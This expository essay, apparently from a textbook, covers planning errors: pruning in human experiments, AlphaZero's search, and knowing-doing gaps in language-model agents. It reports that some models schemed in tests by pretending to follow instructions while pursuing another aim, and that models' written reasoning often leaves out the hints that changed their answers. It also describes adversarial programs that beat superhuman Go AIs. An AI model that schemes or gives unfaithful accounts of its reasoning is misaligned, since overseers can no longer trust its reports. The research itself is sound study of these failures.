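People may also stop examining an option as soon as it looks bad. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied this with 46 people, who used two keys to move between six boxes. From each box, the keys always led to the same two other boxes. A move could gain 20 or 140 pence, lose 20 pence, or lose a larger amount, which was 70 pence for 15 participants, 100 for 16 and 140 for 15. Participants first practised until they could reach a target box on nine attempts out of ten. Each round then started from a random box, and they had to earn as much as they could in two to eight moves. With eight moves, there are 256 possible sequences.

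One three-move sequence began with the large loss, then lost 20 pence and gained 140. For the group with the 140-pence loss, the total was −20 pence, the same as for the best sequence without a large loss, and people reliably chose the one that avoided the loss. For the group with the 70-pence loss, the total was +50, while the alternative still came to −20. People in this group often accepted the loss when they had only three moves to plan. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, they tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain.

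Huys and colleagues explained such choices with a model in which people may stop planning after any move:

value of a move = its reward + (1 − γ) × value of the best continuation

In this model, γ is the chance of stopping, and it can change after a large loss. Suppose the commuter considers a third road, which begins with a long wait at a level crossing, worth −6, and continues with a clear run worth 15. The whole trip is worth 9, better than road B's 7. If γ is 0.1, she values the trip at −6 + 0.9 × 15 = 7.5 and takes it. If the wait raises γ to 0.5, she values it at −6 + 0.5 × 15 = 1.5 and takes road B. Cutting off a branch of the decision tree in this way, without finding out what lies further along it, is called *pruning*.

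In the fitted model, people were more likely to stop planning ahead after a large loss than after other moves. This held for 14 of the 15 people with the 70-pence loss, 12 of the 16 with the 100-pence loss and 14 of the 15 with the 140-pence loss. Pruning cost the 140-pence group nothing, because there was always an equally good sequence without a large loss, but it cost the other groups money. Even so, giving each group its own stopping rates did not improve the model enough to justify the extra complexity. Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a Pavlovian response. People recoil from a loss they only imagine, whether or not this helps, much as the pigeons kept pecking the key when pecking lost them grain.

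The participants were planning. A model that always looked ahead to the end predicted 77% of their choices, and the best model, which included pruning, predicted 91%. A model that used only cached values did far worse than the models that planned. Participants also gave the largest losses about 1.4 times as much weight as the largest gains. This could have explained their choices even if they had considered every sequence, but pruning still improved the model after Huys and colleagues allowed for it.

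Past rewards also distorted the choices in another way. One box often led to the 140-pence gain on the following move. When participants had only one move left, they could not collect that gain, and moving to the box lost 20 pence while the alternative gained 20. They still moved to the box about 40% of the time. (Haas's explanation of Austin's dessert, in the Brains Blog roundtable, relies on the pruning result.)

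Later studies also found pruning. Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, gave the task to 30 people with depression and 31 without. Both groups pruned to about the same degree. The original experiment had found more pruning in healthy people with more depressive symptoms, but this study found no such link. Once the model allowed for pruning, a large gain mattered about three times as much to participants as an equally large loss. Faulkner and colleagues warn that the task does not clearly separate pruning from a preference for risk, so the exact stopping rates are uncertain.

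*Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared 40 people with the disorder to 49 healthy people. Those with the disorder pruned more after large losses, but stopped planning about as often as the healthy group after other moves. Across all participants, those who pruned more earned fewer points. People with the disorder also remembered the moves and rewards less well, scoring 77% on a later test compared with 96%, but the difference in pruning remained after the researchers adjusted for memory. If the same tendency affects people outside the laboratory, someone considering treatment might imagine the first week of withdrawal and stop before considering the benefits. The study does not show whether the pruning came before or after the drug use.

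*Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* reports that people also prune unlikely outcomes. Some outcomes in the study had only a 5% chance of occurring. Pruning saves effort, but ignoring a 5% chance of losing 200 overstates an option's value by 10, which is enough to change many decisions.

Sezener and colleagues doubt that pruning after a loss is a reflex. A sequence that starts with a large loss is less likely to turn out best, so examining the rest of it is less likely to change the choice. A planner that weighs the value of each further planning step against the effort it takes will therefore often stop there. Their simulated planner had no special reaction to losses, yet it pruned more as the loss grew and reproduced much of the human pattern. If they are right, people should prune less when they have more to gain by continuing. The similar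 stopping rates in Huys and colleagues' three groups are evidence against this, but each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Sensible pruning can still preserve an old error because the simulated planner, like Keramati and colleagues' earlier model, uses cached values to select options for further evaluation. The commuter may stop considering a road only because its cached value is outdated and very low.

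### How AlphaZero searches

Engineers often build planning programs that rely on learned evaluations from the start. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that the same design worked for all three games. AlphaZero's neural network has two outputs. One is a policy that gives each possible move a probability. The program uses these probabilities, called the *policy prior*, to decide which moves to examine first. The other output estimates the value of a position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

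To choose a move, the program runs many simulations, each with three steps:

1. It starts from the current position and follows the moves with the highest selection scores until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network estimates the value of that position and gives a prior to each move available there.
3. The program adds the new value to the running average for each move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

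When the simulations end, it plays the move it has tried most often. The selection score in the first step is

score = Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is the move's prior, and n is the number of times the program has tried it. N is the number of simulations that have already chosen a move from this position, and c determines how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the program tries the move and grows slowly while the program tries others.

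The prior lets the program ignore most moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won a chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Search also corrects many of the network's mistakes. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues measured this for AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that played only Go. The network alone, playing the move with the highest prior, had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the program with search reached 5,185. A 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, and search added more than 2,100 points. Planning with learned evaluations can therefore work far better than acting on them directly.

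The program then learns from its own search. Training moves the policy towards the share of visits each move received, so a move with 600 of 800 visits gets a target of 0.75. Training also adjusts the value output to predict who won the game. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better targets. But a move that the search never visits gets a target of 0, so training lowers a prior that was already low.

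### How long a good move can wait

Suppose a position has only two moves. The network favours one of them, and its average value stays at 0.5 however often the program tries it. The other move is better, but the program has not tried it, so its Q counts as 0. Let c be 1.5, and let the two priors add up to 1. (AlphaZero's published settings let c rise slowly during a search, which would shorten very long waits.)

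If the neglected move has a prior of 0.05, then after 78 simulations, all on the favoured move, the scores are

favoured move: 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.95 × √78 / 79 = 0.659

neglected move: 0 + 1.5 × 0.05 × √78 = 0.662

The next simulation tries the neglected move for the first time. One simulation earlier, the favoured move was still slightly ahead. With a prior of 0.001 instead, the same calculation gives a wait of about 113,000 simulations. For small priors, the wait is roughly proportional to 1/P², so halving the prior roughly quadruples the wait.

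AlphaZero examined 16,000 Go positions a second, so it could run 113,000 simulations in about seven seconds. But the same wait before trying a low-prior move applies at every later position in the tree, and a position several moves ahead may receive only a small share of the simulations. In training, the program ran only 800 simulations per move, so a move in this example with a prior below about 0.013 would receive none.

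The first visit to a neglected move may not correct the error either. Suppose the move has a prior of 0.05. If the network correctly values the resulting position at 0.9, the move's score rises to about 1.2 and the search starts to prefer it. But if the network wrongly values the position at −0.2, the search returns to the favoured move and does not try the neglected one again until it has run about 420 simulations. The search then rejects the right move even after examining it, because the same network produced both the low prior and the wrong value.

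### Go programs with a shared blind spot

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a mistake of this kind in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a learned policy, a learned value and search, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against KataGo. The adversary used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies, and its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

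The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, but only 15% when KataGo examined eight positions per move. A version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88%, so a little search had not fully removed the mistake.

The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained another adversary. This one induced KataGo to form a large group of stones in a loop, then captured it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much, at 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of games. That last test did not include the rule against early passing,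 so the comparison is not exact.

More search helps less when the errors in the network's values are in the same direction. If the network is off by about 0.6 in either direction at each position, and the errors are independent, the average over 100 positions is off by only about 0.06. But if it rates every position with such a loop 0.6 too high, the average over those positions is still 0.6 too high, whether the search evaluates 100 of them or 10 million. The search can correct the mistake once it reaches the capture, which may be many moves ahead.

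Most amateurs could beat the adversary. Yet its method also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. The positions the method exploits are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo's excellent results against strong players had done little to reveal the mistake.

Later defences helped only in part. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested programs trained on examples of the attack, programs trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a program with a different kind of neural network. Some resisted the original adversary, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them. One new adversary needed only 8% of the computing power used for its opponent's defence, and it won with a slight variation of the original attack. The defences seem to have taught the programs to avoid particular attacks without correcting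 their general misjudgement of these loops.

### Checking a plan for learned errors

An investigator can change the policy prior and run the search again. In the two-move example, she might average the network's prior with an even one, which raises the neglected move's prior from 0.001 to about 0.25. The search then tries that move after 6 simulations instead of 113,000. If the program now chooses it, the old prior was keeping the search from finding a good option. This works less well when there are many moves, because an even prior over 250 moves gives each only 0.004.

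During training, AlphaZero uses a similar variation, replacing a quarter of the prior with random noise at the start of each search. If the noise gives the neglected move 0.2, its prior rises to 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.05, which is enough for the search to visit it within the usual 800 simulations. The noise changes which moves the search explores, but the same network still evaluates the resulting positions. KataGo was also trained with such noise and still had the blind spot.

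The commuter cannot set her prior numerically, but she can ask which roads a newcomer with a map and the toll notice would consider. This might remind her of the road with the level crossing, which she has stopped thinking about.

To test the scoring, the investigator needs an evaluator that did not learn from the same experience. For the commuter, that could be someone who has driven road A since the toll began. A colleague who last used it a year ago would probably repeat the commuter's mistake. A second Go program might not help, because the method that beat KataGo also beat other programs. Playing the disputed sequence to the end and counting the stones would be safer, but it takes too long to do for every position.

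Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, tested how much people gain from a solver with a different bias. They gave 177 people a version of the pruning task with a new network of boxes in each round. Participants worked in chains of eight, and each person saw the previous person's eight moves and score before choosing. In some chains, an algorithm took the second position. Its designers made it unlikely to stop at large losses but more likely than people to stop elsewhere, so that it would perform about as well as a person overall.

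Where pruning lowered scores, the person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the person in the same place in an all-human chain. The next person's advantage was only about 13 points, which could have been chance, and after that it disappeared. People copied the algorithm's moves less often than human moves with the same score, although they weren't told which were the algorithm's. They also copied human solutions less when these contained more large losses. Independent advice can therefore improve a choice without changing the habit that made the advice necessary, so people may need it each time. In a simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, regular contact with such algorithms preserved some of the gain.

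The planner can also follow neglected options through to the end before comparing them. A computer can easily score all 256 sequences in Huys and colleagues' longest rounds. The commuter can write down the total for each road, including any that start badly, and would then see that the road with the level crossing is worth 9. In Go, a program can try every first move at least once but cannot follow them all to the end of the game. A single visit mostly repeats the network's estimate, so the program should give each neglected move enough simulations to explore what follows.

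Using these checks one at a time helps locate the error. In the two-move example, suppose the investigator forces the program to try the neglected move, and the network values the result at −0.2. The program still prefers the favoured move, which seems to confirm its original choice. If she then replaces the network's estimate with the result of playing the game out, 0.9, the program switches. The prior had led the program to neglect the move, but correcting the prior alone would not have changed the decision.

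When there are too many options to check by hand, researchers can train an adversary to look for the planner's mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did. An adversary that keeps winning proves that the planner has a weakness, but an adversary's failure is weaker evidence that the planner is safe. Some of the defended Go programs beat the old adversary and then lost to a new one.

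## Checking whether the planned choice becomes the action

Suppose the commuter's plan is sound. She has counted the toll, checked her estimates with a colleague who drove road A this week, and chosen road B. At the fork she turns onto road A anyway. Planning again would give her the same answer, so she needs to find out what went wrong between the choice and the turn.

### Three places to look

The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, explains errors on reasoning problems by three requirements of rational thinking. A person needs the relevant knowledge, which he calls *mindware*. She has to detect that her first response may be wrong, and she has to suppress it. For a failed override, these become three questions:

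1. Did she have the knowledge that the better choice required?
2. Did she notice that her usual response needed overriding?
3. Did she hold that response back long enough to do something else?

The order matters because someone without the knowledge has no conflict to notice. A driver who has never heard of the toll feels no conflict at the fork, so it would be a mistake to blame her self-control. On the usual view, which Thompson (2018) summarises, holding back requires people to inhibit the first answer, represent the problem in another way and carry out the steps that lead to the right answer. They also have to be willing to make the effort.

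An investigator can first ask the commuter, away from the road, which route is better now. If she answers road A, she doesn't know that road B is better. If she answers road B, the investigator can put a reminder of the toll on her dashboard on only some evenings. The reminder adds no new facts, so if she takes road B mainly on those evenings, she had been failing to notice the conflict between her habit and what she knows. If she reads the reminder, signals for road B and still turns into road A, she noticed the conflict but did not suppress the old response.

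The answers also show where help would do the most good. Suppose there is a 95% chance that she knows about the toll. When she knows, she notices the conflict on 60% of evenings, and she resists making the old turn on 80% of those. She then takes road B on 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 46%, of evenings. Perfect self-control would raise this to 57%, and a perfect reminder to 76%.

### A model that calculates one choice and makes another

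Language-model agents can fail in a similar way. The *knowing-doing gap* is an agent's failure to take the action that its own reasoning or stored information supports. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured it in Google's Gemma 2 models with a simple game. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a set of coloured buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own fixed average. It has to balance pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far against trying others that might give more.

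A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the agent has pressed this button. The second term favours buttons the agent has rarely pressed. It is infinite for an untried button, so the agent tries every button before it repeats one.

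The researchers told the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write down this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games. To score "knowing", they calculated the true scores and checked whether the model's reasoning gave the right button the highest score. They allowed errors in the exact numbers because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. To score "doing", they called a press optimal if the model chose the button with the highest score, and greedy if it instead chose the highest-scoring button among those already tried.

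The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time. Even then, it pressed the greedy button in 58% of cases and the optimal one, as indicated by its own scores, in only 21%. The paper's introduction gives 64% for greedy choices and does not explain the difference, but either figure is more than twice the rate of optimal choices.

The model clearly had the knowledge, but an example in the paper suggests it went wrong before it acted. It had pressed the blue button four times and the green one seven times. It scored them at 1.17 and 1.47, although the formula gives 1.58 and 1.62, and wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores. It then concluded that green had the highest score and pressed it. The press followed that conclusion, so the model made its mistake in going from the scores to the conclusion. Schmied and colleagues present this as knowing without doing because they measure knowing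 only by the scores.

Much of the gap may arise because the model often fails to try new buttons. While any button remains untried, the optimal choice is always an untried one, but in ordinary games with ten buttons the model tried only 65% of them on average. When the researchers made it press every button once at the start, it could choose well among them and almost matched the UCB rule.

The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, had a different problem. The researchers gave it records of past presses, with the last press repeated up to 100 times. In 96% of its choices, it picked the most frequent button even though another in the record had paid better. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in 14% of its choices. The small model's copying resembles a value-free habit, although the repetition was in the text it had just read and not in its own practice. Schmied and colleagues suspect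 that the copying comes from training models to imitate text. All these models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

### Measuring the gap inside a model

An agent may act badly because it is wrong about its situation, because it prefers the wrong outcome, or because it has the right information and preferences but doesn't act on them.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate such causes in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model moved through a nine-by-nine grid written as text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers analysed 200 attempts with 3,194 moves in total. They trained classifiers, called probes, to read the model's apparent beliefs about its position, the key and the door from its internal activations. They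 also inferred how much the model valued each state from the moves it made. They then defined the gap as

belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Both expectations use the decoded beliefs. In an illustration from the paper, moving up has an expected value of 3.95 and moving right has one of 2.47, so if the model moves right, the gap is 1.48. A gap of zero means that no other move has a higher expected value under the decoded beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong.

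The average gap between the model's decoded beliefs and its actions was 0.467 when the researchers forced it to move without reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. A clearer picture of the grid does not explain the smaller gap, because the decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning. The probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, and their accuracy on whether the model had the key fell from 100% to 89.5%.

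The size of the fall is uncertain because the inferred values were not very accurate. They predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so some of the fall may come from differences between the two sets of values. A separate grid task gives better evidence of a gap. The researchers trained the same kind of value model to predict either the agent's moves or the best moves, and it predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves and 96.0% of the best ones. The activations therefore contained much better information about what to do than the agent's behaviour suggested.

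Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the choice developed. For 1,276 moves, they stopped the reasoning at many points and forced the model to answer. The probability of the model's eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average and stopped changing about halfway through.

New beliefs explained few of the changes in the model's preferred move. The researchers asked the model six questions about its surroundings at each point. Only 14 of the 682 changes came with a change in the correctness of any answer. The model switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers stayed correct, so it could still report the relevant facts.

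### Changing the reasoning and changing the activations

The timing alone does not show whether the reasoning produced the choice or only accompanied it. To find out, the researchers gave the model the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from a second decision that had ended in a different move, then forced an answer. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the move from the second decision an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much reasoning they included. It gave the move it had originally made on the first grid only 0.13 to 0.17.

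The written reasoning therefore influences the action. But the transplanted text may also have described a different position on the grid, so it could have changed the model's beliefs about its situation as well as its preference. The researchers avoided most of this problem with a simpler test, in which they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

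Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers could predict fairly well how decided the model was from its activations at the last dozen tokens of the reasoning (rank correlation 0.77). But when they pushed these activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move only 3.6% of the time, the same as with a random push of equal size. Replacing all of them with activations from another decision produced the intended move 20.8% of the time.

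Finding information in a model with a probe does not show that the model's actions depend on it. Editing the decoded signal may leave the action unchanged because the signal is a by-product of the decision, or because the model also stores the information in places the edit does not reach. The probe in this case also predicted how firm the preference was, not which move it favoured, so there was no strong reason to expect that edits there would change the move. Okcu and colleagues accept that other edits might work better.

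### Is this weakness of will?

*The Seeds of Scheming* (Yang, 2025) argues that language models show akrasia when they "know" the right answer and fail to act on it. The paper's preliminary Akrasia Benchmark has 132 factual questions, such as the capital of France. A model that answers correctly is asked again in different words, again after about 250 tokens of irrelevant text, and again with a temptation to change its answer, such as a claim that many people say London. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B kept at least 99% of its correct answers after rewording or delay, but 83% to 88% under temptation. Under temptation, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini kept 94% to 96% and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B 96% to 97%.

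Yang admits that the measure is much too simple. In one comparison, Qwen scored only a percentage point lower under temptation than after a delay, a difference of about one question. Llama's score dropped more, but this does not show weakness of will, which requires acting against a judgement one still holds. The diner in Nora Heinzelmann's Brains Blog essay, for example, orders dessert while judging that she should not. When Llama says Paris and later says London, there is no evidence that it still judges Paris to be right. It may have changed its view, much as people do in judgement shift, or it may never have had a settled one.

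Yang also asked 11 models whether scheming is the best course of action, and all of them rejected it. Some of the same models have schemed in other researchers' tests, pretending to follow instructions while pursuing another aim. Yang takes this as a strong sign of akrasia. But the models gave their opinions on scheming in general, not on the particular actions taken in the tests, and they did so in separate conversations.

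A better test would be to ask the model which option is best, all things considered, then let it act and ask again, within one conversation. If the model gave the same answer under different wordings but acted against it, the comparison with weakness of will would be more reasonable. Okcu and colleagues found three cases that come close, in which the model walked into a wall and correctly reported that the way was blocked. But they chose these cases because the model had failed, and they asked about the wall in a separate query, so the model may not have used that information when it moved.

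Gemma's button press is further from the classical case, because the model's written conclusion favoured the button it pressed. It looks more like Davidson's version, in which someone's conclusion departs from what her reasons support. Weakness of will also requires acting freely and intentionally, and even a model that passed the better test might not act that way. "Knowing-doing gap" is a safer description because it does not imply that the model has a will.

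### Reasons that come after the choice

An agent may also explain a failed override afterwards as if it had been planned. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they usually gave reasons for the choice they had not made, and sometimes mentioned features that only the rejected face had. If the commuter says at home that she took road A for the bread, her explanation may be equally sincere and unreliable.

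Language models also give reasons that leave out what influenced them. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in about 39%.

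The grid experiments raise the same concern, since about half of the reasoning came after the model's preferred move had settled. In 753 decisions, the model explicitly stated its commitment to the move in the text. Its preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens, so someone who read only the text would have thought the model was still deciding. Okcu and colleagues cite other recent studies in which models settled on an answer well before their reasoning ended.

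Reasoning that follows a choice may still check it. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference later changed in about 9% of cases. Adding one sentence could often change it too. An early preference is therefore reason to suspect, but not enough to show, that the rest of the reasoning has no effect.

To test a model, an investigator can make it answer at several points in its reasoning, then replace later steps with incorrect ones. If the answer had settled before those steps and stays the same after the replacement, the steps probably did not produce it. With the commuter, the investigator can remove the reason she gives, as in the test for competing goals. Suppose she says she takes road A to buy bread. If she takes it again when she knows the bakery is closed, and now says she likes the view, bread was probably not her reason the first time. She may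 have had both reasons, though, so the investigator should ask for all her reasons before removing any.

### Trying harder

If the commuter notices the conflict but cannot hold back the old response, the obvious remedy is to try harder. In a study Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2012, about 200 adults in Germany recorded their desires at random moments for a week. They acted on 17% of the desires they tried to resist and 70% of those they didn't try to resist. This difference may overstate the benefit of effort, because people may not try to resist their strongest desires.

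This remedy would have a limit if self-control ran out with use, as the theory of ego depletion holds. In Roy Baumeister and colleagues' original 1998 experiments, people who had resisted chocolates and eaten radishes gave up sooner on impossible puzzles. A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

But the meta-analysis relied on published studies, which are more likely to have positive results. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same preregistered experiment with 2,141 people and found an effect of 0.04, which is close to zero. Supporters objected that the task had not required enough self-control. Kathleen Vohs, a leading supporter, then helped organise another test with different tasks in 36 laboratories, which found an effect of 0.06 among 3,531 people.

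These results give the commuter no good reason to save her self-control for the fork. But the laboratory tasks lasted only minutes, so the results do not rule out fatigue after a long working day.

Practice may strengthen self-control slightly. A 2017 meta-analysis by Malte Friese and colleagues found that training improved it by about 0.30 standard deviations, although publication bias probably inflated this figure.

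### Avoiding the cue

The commuter could leave work by another exit and take a route that does not pass the bakery sign. Without the sign to trigger the turn, she would have less need to notice the conflict or resist the turn. Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht followed 159 students for a semester and reported in 2017 that those who experienced more temptation made less progress towards their goals. The effort students put into resisting did not predict their progress.

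Experiments also support avoidance. A 2019 Cochrane review led by Gareth Hollands combined 12 comparisons of food placed near people with food placed farther away. People chose or ate 0.60 standard deviations less when the food was farther away. The reviewers had low confidence in the exact size of the effect, and many of the studies took place in laboratories.

Avoiding the cue does not remove the learned response. The commuter may turn into road A the first time she has to use the old exit again, just as extinguished responses often return in the original setting. Avoidance therefore works best when she can avoid the cue permanently.

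### Committing in advance

Before she reaches the fork, she could also give herself another reason to resist the old response, for example by promising a colleague a lift home along road B. The promise helps her hold back at the fork. Having the colleague in the passenger seat can also help her notice, by reminding her of the plan.

Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a stricter commitment with smokers in the Philippines. They offered some of them a savings account to deposit money into for six months. Anyone who then failed a urine test for nicotine lost the whole balance to charity. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't, and the difference was similar in a surprise test at 12 months.

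Only 11% of those offered the account accepted it. If they received the whole benefit, the account raised their chance of passing by 3/0.11, or about 27 percentage points. The commitment may therefore work well for people who choose it. But people will pay to prevent a failure only if they expect it, and a commuter who is confident that she will remember the toll would see no need.

### If-then plans

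A plan such as "I will take road B tonight" does not specify when to act. Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people use *implementation intentions*, which link a specific cue to a specific response. The commuter might decide, "If I see the bakery sign, I will move into the right-hand lane." The sign that used to trigger the old response now reminds her of the new one. This mainly helps her notice when to act, but it can also help her hold back the old response if the new one comes to mind quickly enough. In Hardwick's experiment, people often pressed the old key when they had to move before the new response was ready.

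In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that if-then plans helped people achieve their goals, with an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Benefits can be smaller in ordinary settings. When Katherine Milkman and colleagues prompted employees to write down the date and time they would get a flu shot, the vaccination rate rose from 33% to about 37%.

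If-then plans seem to work less well against established responses. A 2011 review by Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues found an effect size of 0.51 for eating more healthy food but only 0.29 for eating less unhealthy food. In a study of smokers by Thomas Webb and colleagues, the plans reduced smoking among people with weak or moderate habits but not strong ones. The commuter should therefore plan the lane change and not just tell herself to avoid road A. If her habit of taking the old turn is very strong, she may also need to avoid the sign.

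An agent's designers can build in a similar rule. Schmied and colleagues made Gemma press every untried button first. This in effect gave it the plan "if a button is untried, press it", so the model no longer had to turn its own calculation into an unfamiliar action.

### Training the agent to follow its reasoning

Developers can also change the learned response by further training. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the two smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning and pressed buttons, and training strengthened the reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards. Both models earned higher rewards after training. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points. The share of its choices that copied frequent presses fell from 70% to 35% when the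 record contained no more than ten repetitions, but stayed high when there were many more.

When the researchers gave the model an extra point during training each time it tried a new button, it tried about 70% of the buttons, compared with 50% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training also raised the smallest model's average result against a random opponent in noughts and crosses from 0.15 to 0.75, where a loss counts as −1 and a win as 1.

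Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, before any fine-tuning. A fine-tuning method that needs less memory did not improve that model's decisions. Better scores after training could come from better reasoning, a closer link between reasoning and action, or an improved learned response that no longer depends on the reasoning.

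*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aimed to strengthen the link between plan and action. It trained small models to answer questions about scientific papers by writing a plan and then following it. Without such training, a model may correctly infer that the answer is in another section and still repeat the same search. The trained 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as 32-billion-parameter models on a score that combines correct answers with the number of steps taken. Compared with a standard reinforcement-learning method, the training raised accuracy by only 0.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one, and raised the combined score by 4.9% and 3.5% respectively. These scores do not measure how often the models acted on correct reasoning. The training rewarded correct answers, with a bonus for plans written confidently, but did not directly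 check whether the actions followed the plan.

Training can also remove the need for an override. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model to imitate 32,000 games played by the UCB rule. It did about as well as the rule whether the examples included the written calculations or only the button presses. The model trained on presses alone had learned a good policy, but it wasn't planning when it chose a button. An investigator who wants to know whether a trained agent can still override its learned response has to change the game so that the agent's reasoning leads to a different action from the one it learned. For example, she could announce that the button that has earned the most points so far will now take points away, and see whether the agent stops pressing it before losing any.
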